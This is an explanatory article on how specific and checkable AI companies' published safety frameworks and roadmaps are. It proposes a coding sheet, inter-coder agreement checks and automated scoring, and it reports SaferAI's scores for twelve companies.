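# Vague and checkable promises in published plans for safe transformative AI

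## The plans and what makes a promise checkable

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable of changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, often under the name AGI (artificial general intelligence), and have published plans for doing so safely. Researchers who do not speak for those companies have published lists of what a developer ought to do before such systems arrive. The plans and lists consist largely of statements about future conduct. Some of these statements name a specific act and a date, while others are so vague that they would be true of almost anything a company did.

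Developers' plans include essays, safety frameworks and roadmaps. In an essay on AGI, a company or its chief executive describes what they expect the technology to bring and the principles they intend to follow. A safety framework is a standing policy in which the company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and describes what it will do if it finds one. A roadmap adds dates. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, had five dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as of 19 October 2026. The first, a policy proposal, was due on 15 December, and the last, a broad set of security improvements, was due by 1 July 2027. The company keeps a public log of its changes to the list.

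The items in an outside checklist take the form "developers should" and apply to every developer, but the author has no power over those developers. Some narrower pieces of this kind cover a single duty. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published one on what companies should share about the risks of their most advanced models.

### How safety frameworks spread

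The idea of a safety framework came from outside the companies. Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, with first suggesting "responsible scaling policies". When it announced its own policy, it named the originator as ARC Evals, the centre's testing team, which later became METR. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023, calling it a "public commitment to a concrete framework" that would evolve over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is the ninth edition and the fifth to take effect in 2026, so any claim that Anthropic "promised" something has to name the version.

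One company's policy became a model for the industry at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

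*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Five are about managing risk. In these, the signatories promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, say what they would do if a model reached one, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. One paragraph on accountability covers internal governance and resources. In the last two, on openness, the companies promised to report publicly on how they carried out the other commitments, with an exception for sensitive information, and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in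 judging their models and conduct.

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in those eight paragraphs. It softens the commitments on assessing risk before and during training, using evaluation results, involving home governments in setting thresholds, and sharing unpublished details with trusted bodies. A note to the text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do so. Since the main text assigns the assessment to the signatories themselves, a company could satisfy the note with a threshold that only its own staff can test.

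METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, though METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still showed signatories without one. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some arrangement for accountability and a provision for updates. Nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. METR recorded whether each element was present, so a firm rule and a mild intention count the same. The tally therefore shows which subjects the frameworks cover, but not how far the companies bound themselves.

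### What makes a promise checkable

A promise is any statement by a company about its own future conduct. Some promises are commitments, which the company presents as binding, and others are goals, which it says it will try to meet. Anthropic makes both kinds. It introduces the governance section of its policy with "we commit", but describes the items on its roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it will grade its own progress. Whether anyone can check a promise depends on how exactly it is worded, so a goal can be easier to check than a commitment.

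A promise is checkable if an outsider could say, at a known time and from evidence open to them, whether the company kept it. That takes four things:

- a named actor and a named act;
- a time by which the act is due, or a trigger (an event or test result) that makes it due;
- a test that separates success from failure;
- evidence that someone outside the company can see.

One of Anthropic's goals from February 2026 has nearly all the features that make a promise checkable. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company committed to building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. The method would attack the company's own chemical and biological weapons filters, and the target date was 1 January 2027. It had to match or exceed what all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for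 finding jailbreaks, could do together. The goal therefore specifies the actor, the act, the date and the standard of comparison, but its provision for evidence is weaker. The company committed to a report comparing the two sets of findings but not to publishing it, and the word it chose for the comparison, "substantial", leaves room for judgement. Outsiders can see whether the company claims success by the date, but how well they can check that claim depends on how much of the comparison the company chooses to show.

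Because of this fourth requirement, a promise can be precise without being checkable. The same February list included a goal about data retention, or how long the company stores what customers send to its models. Anthropic committed to completing "a comprehensive internal report" on the subject by 1 April 2026. The task and deadline are clear, but the report was for internal use, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word that it exists. Within six weeks of finishing the report, the company would also either publish a new goal or announce that it would not. Anyone can check a web page for that, but outsiders can't observe when the report is finished and the six weeks begin. Including a number doesn't make a promise checkable either if outsiders can't do the counting. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted versions of its Risk Reports, its regular public assessments of the dangers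 of its models, to at least 200 employees, but outsiders can't see how many employees are shown them.

A loose promise can also be checkable, provided it is precise enough for a reader to tell whether it was kept. For example, the company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a reader can tell that it has missed the deadline if seven months pass without one.

Outsiders differ in how much they can see. A member of the public sees what the company publishes. A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement may see far more, and if the reviewer is free to publish a verdict, the public learns some of it secondhand. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. Such a review could cover the 200 employees, but the clause doesn't commit the company to publishing the result. Until someone publishes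 it, only the reviewer can check the promise.

Under this definition, whether a promise is checkable doesn't depend on its value or on the company's honesty. A company could promise to publish a one-page safety statement every Monday, which everyone could check but which would make nobody safer. A company may also scrupulously keep a promise that no outsider can verify, but outsiders then can't distinguish it from a company that did nothing.

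In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. But the institute said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. This complaint fits the definition closely, since without a threshold there is no test of success, without an audit there may be no evidence, and without a named decision-maker there is no actor.

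### Five kinds of looseness

Critics tend to call all such defects vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, a study of twelve companies' frameworks, attributes three problems to "vague commitments": readers cannot predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it kept its word. But at least five things can make a promise loose, and fixing one may not fix another.

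A word is vague, in the strict sense, if it has borderline cases. The promise "We will delay release if the model gives substantial help to hackers" is vague because informed people who had seen every test result could still disagree about whether help somewhere between trivial and decisive was "substantial." Anthropic's security goal for July 2027 is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. Nine in ten would surely count and four in ten would not, but it is unclear whether six in ten would. Giving a number leaves fewer borderline cases, as when Anthropic explains that by "competitive costs" it means within a factor of five.

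An ambiguous promise has two readings, each of which may be precise. "We will test our models bimonthly" could mean twice a month or every two months. Anthropic found a less obvious case in version 3.0 of its policy, which set a threshold at AI compressing two years of past progress into one. This could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, which are different because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. Earlier, in October 2024, the company reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days beyond a three-month interval and that its policy had defined the interval ambiguously. An author can remove an ambiguity completely by choosing one reading, but can usually only reduce vagueness.

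A promise can also be too general. "We will do research on AI safety" has hardly any borderline cases and only one natural reading, but it covers so many acts that a single short paper would satisfy it. The Seoul paragraph in which companies agree to invest continually in their ability to meet the other commitments has the same problem, since a signatory could probably satisfy it just by continuing to employ a safety team.

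A conditional promise can be precise, such as "If a model can break into a corporate network unaided, we will withhold it for ninety days." But the developer doesn't have to act until the condition is met, and an outsider may never learn that it has been. Anthropic's policy includes a promise to delay development if the company has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The company cannot break that promise while either condition is unmet. Someone who counted unbroken promises would still give the company credit for it, which is a reason to record separately the promises whose conditions have never been met.

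Some promises leave the decision to the company's discretion, as in "We will delay release whenever our safety team considers the risk too high." Even full information would not help an outsider much in checking this promise, because it is about the company's opinion, and the company is the authority on that. A plan can include exact figures and still leave the company this discretion. In a passage that METR quotes, xAI introduces its framework as an outline of the quantitative thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves xAI free not to use them.

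Anthropic has drawn the same objection. Its current policy relies less on fixed lists of safeguards than on arguments that a model is safe enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on version 3.0, Zvi Mowshowitz objected, "They decide what is a good argument," and concluded that almost no meaningful commitments remained on decisions about releasing models. The policy's text largely supports him on those decisions, since the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. His objection has been slightly weaker since version 3.2, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, request an external review of a Risk Report, though that review may be private. His objection does not apply to the promises about publication, such as the Risk Report every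 three to six months, because they leave the company much less to decide.

Sentences in published plans often combine several of the five. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that a competitor is using a markedly better safeguard at comparable or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match that safeguard. This promise is conditional, it relies on the vague words "strong" and "significant", and Anthropic itself judges the evidence.

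### Promises and recommendations

A checklist might contain the item "Developers should have an independent body test each model before release." The item names an act and a time, and an investigator can assess its wording just as they would a company's promise. But it is a recommendation that binds nobody, and its author, who will never train a model, can neither keep nor break it. Checklists and developer plans can therefore be compared on their wording but not on whether they are kept. An investigator may still check whether a company does what the checklist recommends, but this shows how closely the company's conduct matches someone else's advice rather than whether the company keeps its word.

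Companies publish recommendations as well as promises. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommends what governments should do about the most serious risks. Its scaling policy includes a table with one column for the company's own plans and another for "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For AI able to automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even malicious insiders with the fullest access could use their systems to cause a catastrophe, and that they keep security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Its own plans are to explore unusually strong security, keep central records of its AI development and regularly check how its models behave. Reading the whole table as a set of promises would considerably overstate what Anthropic undertook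 to do.

Some weaker sentences fall between the columns. On the risk of its own AI systems carrying out sabotage, Anthropic writes that it expects to meet the industry-wide standard continually but cannot guarantee it. This is still a promise, because it describes Anthropic's own future conduct, but a very weak one. Outsiders also sometimes write texts that look like promises. METR offers sample safety frameworks for companies to adapt, but its *Published company policies* states that these are illustrative and "do not represent recommendations."

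Whether a sentence is a promise or a suggestion depends on who adopts it. Before September 2023, the responsible scaling policy was only a suggestion from outside, so nobody could break it.

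## How to code a plan for specificity

Coding means sorting pieces of text into categories by written rules, so that people can count the pieces and compare texts. Political scientists code election manifestos to find out how many promises parties keep, and scholars of international relations have sorted treaties by how tightly they bind governments. Both methods can be adapted to safety frameworks. A company writes its framework alone, as a party writes its manifesto, and it usually interprets its own promises, as governments often do under treaties.

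### Preparing the text

A coder should first save a dated copy of the plan, note its version number, and save any linked page that holds a definition, because a plan can change several times a year. Anthropic, for example, put five editions of its policy into effect in 2026. Studies of promises also change between versions. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) covers 18,743 pledges in 54 election campaigns, while the version that Royed, Thomson and colleagues published in 2017 covers more than 20,000 pledges in 57 campaigns.

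Next, the coder decides which documents count before reading them closely. Petry and Duval, who study Canadian parties, warn that subjective judgements about what counts as a pledge, and what counts as keeping one, can undermine the data. They therefore state in advance where they look for pledges and what qualifies. An AI company may publish a framework, a roadmap, essays, blog posts and model cards, which describe individual models and their test results. Pooling all of these favours companies that publish a lot, which is one reason Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored only frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. But scoring only frameworks would leave out Anthropic's roadmap, which contains most of the company's dated goals. A coder can include both frameworks and roadmaps by labelling each promise with its document type and counting each type separately.

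Much of the text will then drop out because it promises nothing. Mueller, in a doctoral thesis on election promises, classified more than 1,200 national and regional manifestos and found that only about half of their sentences were about the future. Frameworks also contain definitions, background and accounts of past work. Sentences in the present tense are harder to classify, because "We test every frontier model before release" may describe a habit or state a rule. It is reasonable to read such a sentence as a promise in a standing policy and as a description in a blog post, but the coder has to decide this beforehand and apply the decision to every company.

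What remains has to be split into single promises, each with one actor and one act. The following rules settle most cases:

- Split at the verbs. "We will test the model and publish the results" makes two promises, because the company could keep one and break the other.
- Keep several objects of one verb together, unless they have different deadlines or standards. Otherwise a company gains promises merely by listing the risks it tests for.
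- Keep a condition with its act. "If the model passes the threshold, we will pause training" is one promise.
- Count a repeated promise once, in its fullest wording.
- If a sentence has no actor, record the gap instead of filling it.
- Put recommendations to governments or to the whole industry on a separate list.

To apply the rule on repeats, the coder needs a test for when two sentences make the same promise. Thomson and colleagues treated pledges by two parties as similar if keeping one would at least partly fulfil the other, so a promise to cut a tax rate from 20% to 15% matched one to cut it to 17.5%. That test is too loose for a safety plan because it would merge a strong promise in the summary with a weaker one in the body. Under a stricter test, the coder merges two sentences only if keeping either promise would always mean keeping the other. When the wordings differ in strength,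 the coder records both and notes the conflict.

Splitting can separate a promise from the words that limit it, so the coder now attaches footnotes, definitions and exit clauses to every promise they modify. In the Seoul commitments, for example, the exception for sensitive information belongs with the promise to report publicly. A general clause such as "we may revise this policy at any time" belongs with every promise in the document. This lowers all the plan's scores alike, so it doesn't affect comparisons between promises within the plan, but it can matter a good deal when the coder compares the plan with one that has no such clause.

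An invented plan might read: "Before each major release we will test the model for hacking ability and share the results with the government where appropriate. The board may waive this in an emergency." A footnote defines a major release as one that the company expects to raise capabilities markedly. The passage contains two promises, one to test and one to share the results. The footnote applies to both, since both depend on there being a major release. "Where appropriate" most naturally limits only the sharing. The waiver is ambiguous because "this" could mean the sharing or the whole procedure, so the coder should attach it to both promises and record the doubt. *Narrow but underdetermined*, an article on coding election pledges, argues that even a strict definition, one requiring a clear commitment to a verifiable act, leaves room for interpretation, for instance when coders give different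 weight to the parts of a statement.

### A code sheet of six questions

After separating the promises and attaching their modifiers, the coder scores each promise. The sheet below is an illustration, not an established instrument, and its cut-offs are a matter of judgement.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act: who will do what? | No recognisable act ("take safety seriously") | An act so broad that very different conduct would fit ("do research on risks") | A named actor and an act that a stranger could recognise |
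| Time or trigger: when is it due? | Nothing stated | Approximate ("regularly", "in due course") | A date, an interval or a defined event |
| Test: what separates success from failure? | No conduct would clearly count as failure | Clear cases at both ends and a wide middle ("substantial") | People with the same information would agree |
| Outside evidence: who can see? | Only the company | A reviewer under confidentiality, or the public in part | Anyone |
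| Force of the verb | "may", "will consider" | "aim to", "expect to", "endeavour to" | "will", "must", "commit to" |
| Exits: how can the company get out? | At its own discretion | Under stated conditions that it judges itself | No exit, or a narrow one that somebody else judges |

The questions on act, time, test and evidence cover the four things that make a promise checkable. The questions on verb and exits separately cover its force, meaning how far it binds the company. Anthropic's roadmap goals, for example, score low on force and high on time.

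This separation comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which describes international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds a state, precision is how unambiguously it defines the required conduct, and delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but gives third parties almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise, but its signatories expressly made it non-binding. A roadmap of exact but non-binding goals is much like the Helsinki Final Act.

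The sheet's questions on act, time and test cover precision, and those on verb and exits cover obligation. Abbott and colleagues rank precision from rules that leave only narrow issues of interpretation down to rules where it is "impossible to determine whether conduct complies". The lowest rank corresponds to a 0 for test on the sheet. Their examples of weak obligation include the International Monetary Fund's articles, which require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies, with "due regard" to their circumstances. Their examples also show why it matters who judges an exit. The European human rights convention lets states restrict some rights when this is "necessary in a democratic society", but a court supervises the exception. Most arms control treaties let a party decide for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests and, if so, withdraw. The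 European clause would score 2 on the sheet if the coder found it narrow enough, and the arms control clause would score 1.

The question on evidence is only partly based on delegation, since an outsider may be able to see what a company did without having any authority to rule on it. But delegation also explains why wording matters so much in company plans. Abbott and colleagues point out that when no court or similar body can interpret an imprecise rule, the people it should govern usually interpret it themselves. American antitrust law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", an imprecise phrase that works because courts have spent decades giving it a definite meaning. Most framework promises have no such body to interpret them. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, may change this to some extent, as it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework,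 though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

The sheet treats testability and firmness as separate, following research on election pledges. Thomson and colleagues count a statement as a pledge only if it commits the party to a single, definite act or result and evidence can show whether that came about. They accept soft wording such as "we support" if the support is unequivocal, and reject firm but untestable wording, such as a promise to ensure that the government "shows respect for families". They discard untestable statements because they want to count how many pledges parties keep. Someone measuring a plan's specificity, however, has to keep those statements and score them 0 for test, because otherwise a company with five exact promises and ninety-five empty ones would look perfectly specific.

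In AI policy, the tool most similar to the sheet is a rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, made concrete by 21 indicators, and grades each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Most of the rubric concerns whether a framework would work and whether the company is able and likely to follow it. The sheet uses parts of only four of the 21 indicators. It takes the requirement for precise and consistent terms from clarity, the requirement for pass and fail criteria from comprehensiveness, and the question of who is responsible from ownership. The sheet's question on evidence draws partly on the indicator for implementation audits, which covers whether third parties examine how the company carries out its framework.

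Alaga and colleagues concede that evaluators may struggle to tell their six grades apart, particularly in the middle. Three scores per question lose some detail but leave fewer boundaries to argue over. The hardest one is usually between 1 and 2 on the test. British government guidance, quoted in Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), offers a helpful standard for it: thresholds should be such that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model had met them. By that standard, "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical or biological weapons, from OpenAI's December 2023 framework, earns a 1 at most, and Pistillo cites it as wording on which observers could reasonably differ.

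A high specificity score doesn't make a promise demanding. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour. A sign saying "drive slowly" may slow them down, while a precise limit of 55 won't.

### Three promises coded

The next table uses the sheet to score promises by Microsoft, Google DeepMind and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It shortens each promise to its core and omits the surrounding text. The scores illustrate the method and are not a verdict on the frameworks now in force, because a neighbouring sentence or a later revision could change a score.

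| Promise in short form | Act | Time | Test | Evidence | Verb | Exits | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft will re-evaluate models at least every six months | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| G42 will have external audits every year | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Google DeepMind aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

Microsoft's promise has an actor, a recognisable act and a fixed interval. It gets only 1 for the test because a quick rerun of a few evaluations and a full new round would both count as re-evaluation. It gets 0 for evidence because the short form doesn't oblige the company to publish the results or even announce that it ran the tests. If the full document promises a public summary of each round, the coder attaches that sentence and the evidence score rises to 1 or 2.

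G42's interval is equally clear, but the act is less so. Alaga and colleagues distinguish expert reviews, which examine whether a framework would be effective, from implementation audits, which examine whether the company does what the framework requires. "External audits" could mean either, so the act scores 1. The test also scores 1, because an audit of any depth would satisfy the wording. The evidence scores 1 because at least one outsider, the auditor, will see something, although the public may never read the findings.

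Google DeepMind's promise doesn't specify what the company would tell the authorities or which authorities are appropriate. If the company told nobody, it could reply that no authority was appropriate, or that it had aimed to inform one but failed. No conduct would clearly break the promise, so the test scores 0. The short form has no date either. A trigger in the same sentence would raise the score for time to 2 if it were a defined event, or to 1 if it were looser, such as a risk that "seems serious".

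The odd-looking 2 for exits in this last row is an artefact of the sheet. A promise that requires almost nothing doesn't need an exit clause. To avoid penalising "appropriate" twice, the coder has counted it only under the test, where it weakens the promise most, which leaves nothing to enter under exits. One remedy is to write "not applicable" for exits whenever the test scores 0.

### What an average hides

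Microsoft's and G42's promises have the same mean score, but they differ in whether anyone outside the company can check them, which matters most to an outsider. Somebody outside G42 will know each year whether an audit happened, whereas under the short form of Microsoft's promise, nobody outside the company will know whether it re-evaluated anything. Averaging hides this difference because a high score for a firm verb can offset a low score for missing evidence.

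An invented promise shows the problem more clearly: "By 1 January 2027 we will bring our published security rules up to a responsible standard." It names an act and a date, uses a firm verb, has no exit, and concerns rules that anyone can read, so it scores 2 on five of the six questions. It scores 0 on the test question because the company could defend almost any set of rules as responsible. Its mean is 10 divided by 6, or about 1.67, which is higher than that of any promise in the table, yet on 2 January 2027 nobody could say whether the company had kept it. A promise that scored 1 on all six questions would have a mean of only 1.0, but outsiders could at least recognise clear cases of success and failure.

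A promise needs an act, a time, a test and evidence to be checkable, and high scores on three of these can't make up for a missing fourth. A coder should therefore take the lowest of the four scores and treat a 0 on any of them as "not checkable". By this rule, Microsoft's and Google DeepMind's short forms get 0 and G42's gets 1. The scores for verb and exits stay in their own columns, since a weak verb makes a promise less binding but no harder to check.

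Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade for similar reasons. A framework with F for credibility and robustness and A for everything else would, they write, not be praiseworthy. They expect readers to average the grades anyway, and so suggest a formula in a footnote that multiplies the three groups of criteria (effectiveness, adherence and assurance), each with its own weight. Multiplying does punish low scores, and a zero in one group brings the whole product to zero. But the weights in that formula have no effect on how frameworks rank. If *E*, *A* and *S* are the three scores, then

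(*w*₁*E*) × (*w*₂*A*) × (*w*₃*S*) = (*w*₁*w*₂*w*₃) × *EAS*,

so every framework's product is multiplied by the same constant. To make effectiveness count for more than assurance, one would have to raise the scores to different powers.

The safest way to summarise a whole plan is to count its promises and report how many have a date, how many have a test and how many are checkable, rather than rank it on a single scale. Abbott and colleagues listed the eight combinations of high and low obligation, precision and delegation roughly by how legalised each was, but warned that the table was not a strict ordering. Counts, however, give a promise to update a web page the same weight as a promise to halt training. A coder can deal with this by marking beforehand the handful of promises that bear on dangerous capabilities and reporting them separately.

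### Whether two coders agree

These scores are of little use if another person using the same coding sheet would give different ones. The usual check is to have two people code the same promises independently, for example by marking each of 50 promises as dated or undated, and then measure how often they agree.

| | Coder B: dated | Coder B: undated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: dated | 10 | 4 | 14 |
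| Coder A: undated | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 16 | 34 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 40 of the 50 promises, or 80%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Coder A labels 28% of the promises dated and coder B labels 32% dated. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "dated" for 0.28 × 0.32, or about 9% of promises, and "undated" for 0.72 × 0.68, or about 49%. They would therefore have agreed on about 58% by chance alone.

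Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement that the coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The two coders' kappa is about 0.5, which is moderate by common rules of thumb. Many researchers would want something nearer 0.8 before relying on the data.

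Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category is rare, as dated promises may well be. Suppose both coders had called 2 promises dated and 44 undated, and had disagreed on the other 4, with each coder alone calling 2 of them dated. Their agreement would rise to 92%, but kappa would fall to about 0.46, because two people who call nearly everything undated would agree most of the time by chance. Publishing the full table of agreements and disagreements is best because it lets readers calculate both figures.

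For the scores of 0, 1 and 2, weighted kappa treats a split between 0 and 2 as worse than a split between 1 and 2. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, can handle more than two coders and missing scores. Neither statistic is a substitute for reading the disputed promises. In the invented case, the ten disagreements might all involve phrases such as "before our next major release", which one coder counted as a date and the other did not, and adding one rule would then settle them.

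Election research suggests that finding promises is harder than judging whether they were kept. Nine researchers working with Thomson and colleagues independently marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservative manifesto of 2008. Together they marked 99 different statements, and on average any two researchers had both marked 74% of them. This measure is stricter than simple agreement because it excludes statements that nobody marked. Reported figures within single countries ranged from 80% in Ireland to 94% in Sweden. When seven researchers judged whether parties had kept 40 pledges fully, partly or not at all, pairs of them agreed 93% of the time.

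That 93% probably overstates the method's reliability a little. The specialist on each country gave the others the evidence, so the exercise tested how people weigh the same evidence, not whether they would have found the same facts. The figure also isn't corrected for chance agreement. Even so, the gap between the two exercises is a reason to test how coders split a plan into promises separately from how they score those promises. If one coder splits a framework into 60 promises and another splits it into 90, kappa on the promises they share will miss most of their disagreement.

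Coders should calculate agreement before they discuss their differences. They can then settle the disputed scores together, perhaps as in a Delphi study, one of the methods Alaga and colleagues recommend for applying their rubric. Participants grade alone, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and may then change their grades. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge the risk that participants will defer to the best-known expert instead of following the best argument.

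Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two people who both read "we will consider pausing" as a promise to pause will agree perfectly, and a whole group can share that habit. Mueller gave non-expert coders detailed instructions and the same manifesto sentences that pledge scholars had coded, and found that the scholars used a much narrower idea of what a pledge is. He suggests that this may help explain why academic studies find that more promises are kept than the public believes. A report on company plans could have the same problem if its readers see a promise in every well-meaning sentence and its coders do not. Printing the borderline sentences along with the scores lets readers apply their own standard.

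### Automated measures

Hand-coding a thirty-page framework takes days, and coding every edition from a dozen companies takes months. Three kinds of automated measure could shorten the work, but each has a characteristic way of failing.

The simplest method is a word list. Researchers who study company filings count weak modal words such as "may", "might" and "could", and treat a high share of them as a sign of hedged language. This takes little effort and gives the same result every time, but the force of a promise often depends on the next word. "We will consider delaying release" contains "will" and no weak modals, so a list counts it as firm, although it commits the company only to considering a delay. A list would also miss "we will seek to", "we will explore" and the monetary fund's "endeavor". It can also mark firm statements as weak. "Staff may not release a model without approval"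 is a flat prohibition, and "auditors may inspect any record" gives outsiders a right, but both contain "may". The list may also count the month of May. Adding phrases such as "will consider" and "as appropriate" fixes only the cases that somebody has thought of.

A classifier can learn to code specificity from hundreds or thousands of passages that people have labelled. Researchers have done this with corporate climate reports, using language models such as ClimateBERT, which was further trained on climate texts. One classifier decides whether a paragraph contains a commitment, and another decides whether the paragraph is specific. The share of commitments that are unspecific is then used as a measure of "cheap talk". The parallel with AI companies is close, but this method is unsuited to judging single promises, because a paragraph gets only one label even if it gives an exact date for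 one act and expresses a vague hope about another. A classifier may also learn to treat any figure as a sign of specificity, even in a sentence with no testable promise, such as "We published 14 papers in 2025 and will keep taking safety seriously". A classifier trained on climate reports would probably do worse on safety frameworks, because climate targets tend to have a quantity, a base year and an end year, whereas many promises in safety frameworks depend on a trigger.

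Election pledges provide the closest thing to a test of machine learning on promises. Attempts to detect pledges this way have mostly failed to match human coders, chiefly because recognising a pledge requires knowing the context. Random mistakes in the training labels cost a classifier some accuracy, but if the labellers all make the same mistake, the classifier learns to repeat it. Hiring cheap student or crowd coders is unlikely to fix this, since they tend to be good enough at coding plain features, such as whether a sentence has a date, but unreliable on features that call for interpretation, such as whether a condition makes a promise empty.

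Large language models can now take the place of the coder. An investigator gives the model the code sheet, a promise and everything attached to it, and asks for six scores and the words that justify each. This avoids the crudest errors, since a model can read "will consider" as a unit and follow a reference to a footnote. But a model may fill a gap from what it knows about the company, for instance by crediting a promise with a deadline from an older edition of the plan. The scores can also shift when the investigator rewords the instructions or the developer updates the model, so the exact prompt and model version belong in the record with the dated copy of the plan. Running the same model twice is no substitute for a second coder, because both runs may repeat the same error. Using a company's model to score that company's own promises creates a conflict of interest, so a comparison with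 another developer's model would be a sensible precaution.

Any tool's scores need the same test as a person's: calculating kappa for each question against promises that people have coded by hand. A tool may do very well on dates and badly on exits, which an overall figure would hide.

For now, automation is most useful for finding candidate sentences, which people then split and score. The program may reject some sentences that contain promises, and the investigator can estimate how many by reading a random sample of the rejects. Suppose the program rejects 800 of 1,000 sentences, and the investigator reads 100 of those and finds promises in 5. The program has then probably missed about 40 sentences that contain promises, though the margin of error is wide. If those include the sentences on when the company would stop, the investigator will have to read the whole document.

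## How specific the developers' plans are

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has scored twelve safety frameworks by hand. Stelling and colleagues read more than 100 pages from the companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit, and scored each company against 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they published the quotations they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the score against the quoted text. The third version of their paper gives different figures from the earlier ones, so anyone who quotes a score should say which version it comes from.

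### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The criteria come from an earlier proposal, partly by the same people, to apply risk management from nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries to AI. They form four groups of equal weight. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they would lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company would accept and which measurements would show that the risk had exceeded that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Within each group, criteria judged more important have more weight.

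A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". On the criterion for how often companies test their models, Anthropic scored 100% because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power after which it would test again. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance had risen sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

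| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
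| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
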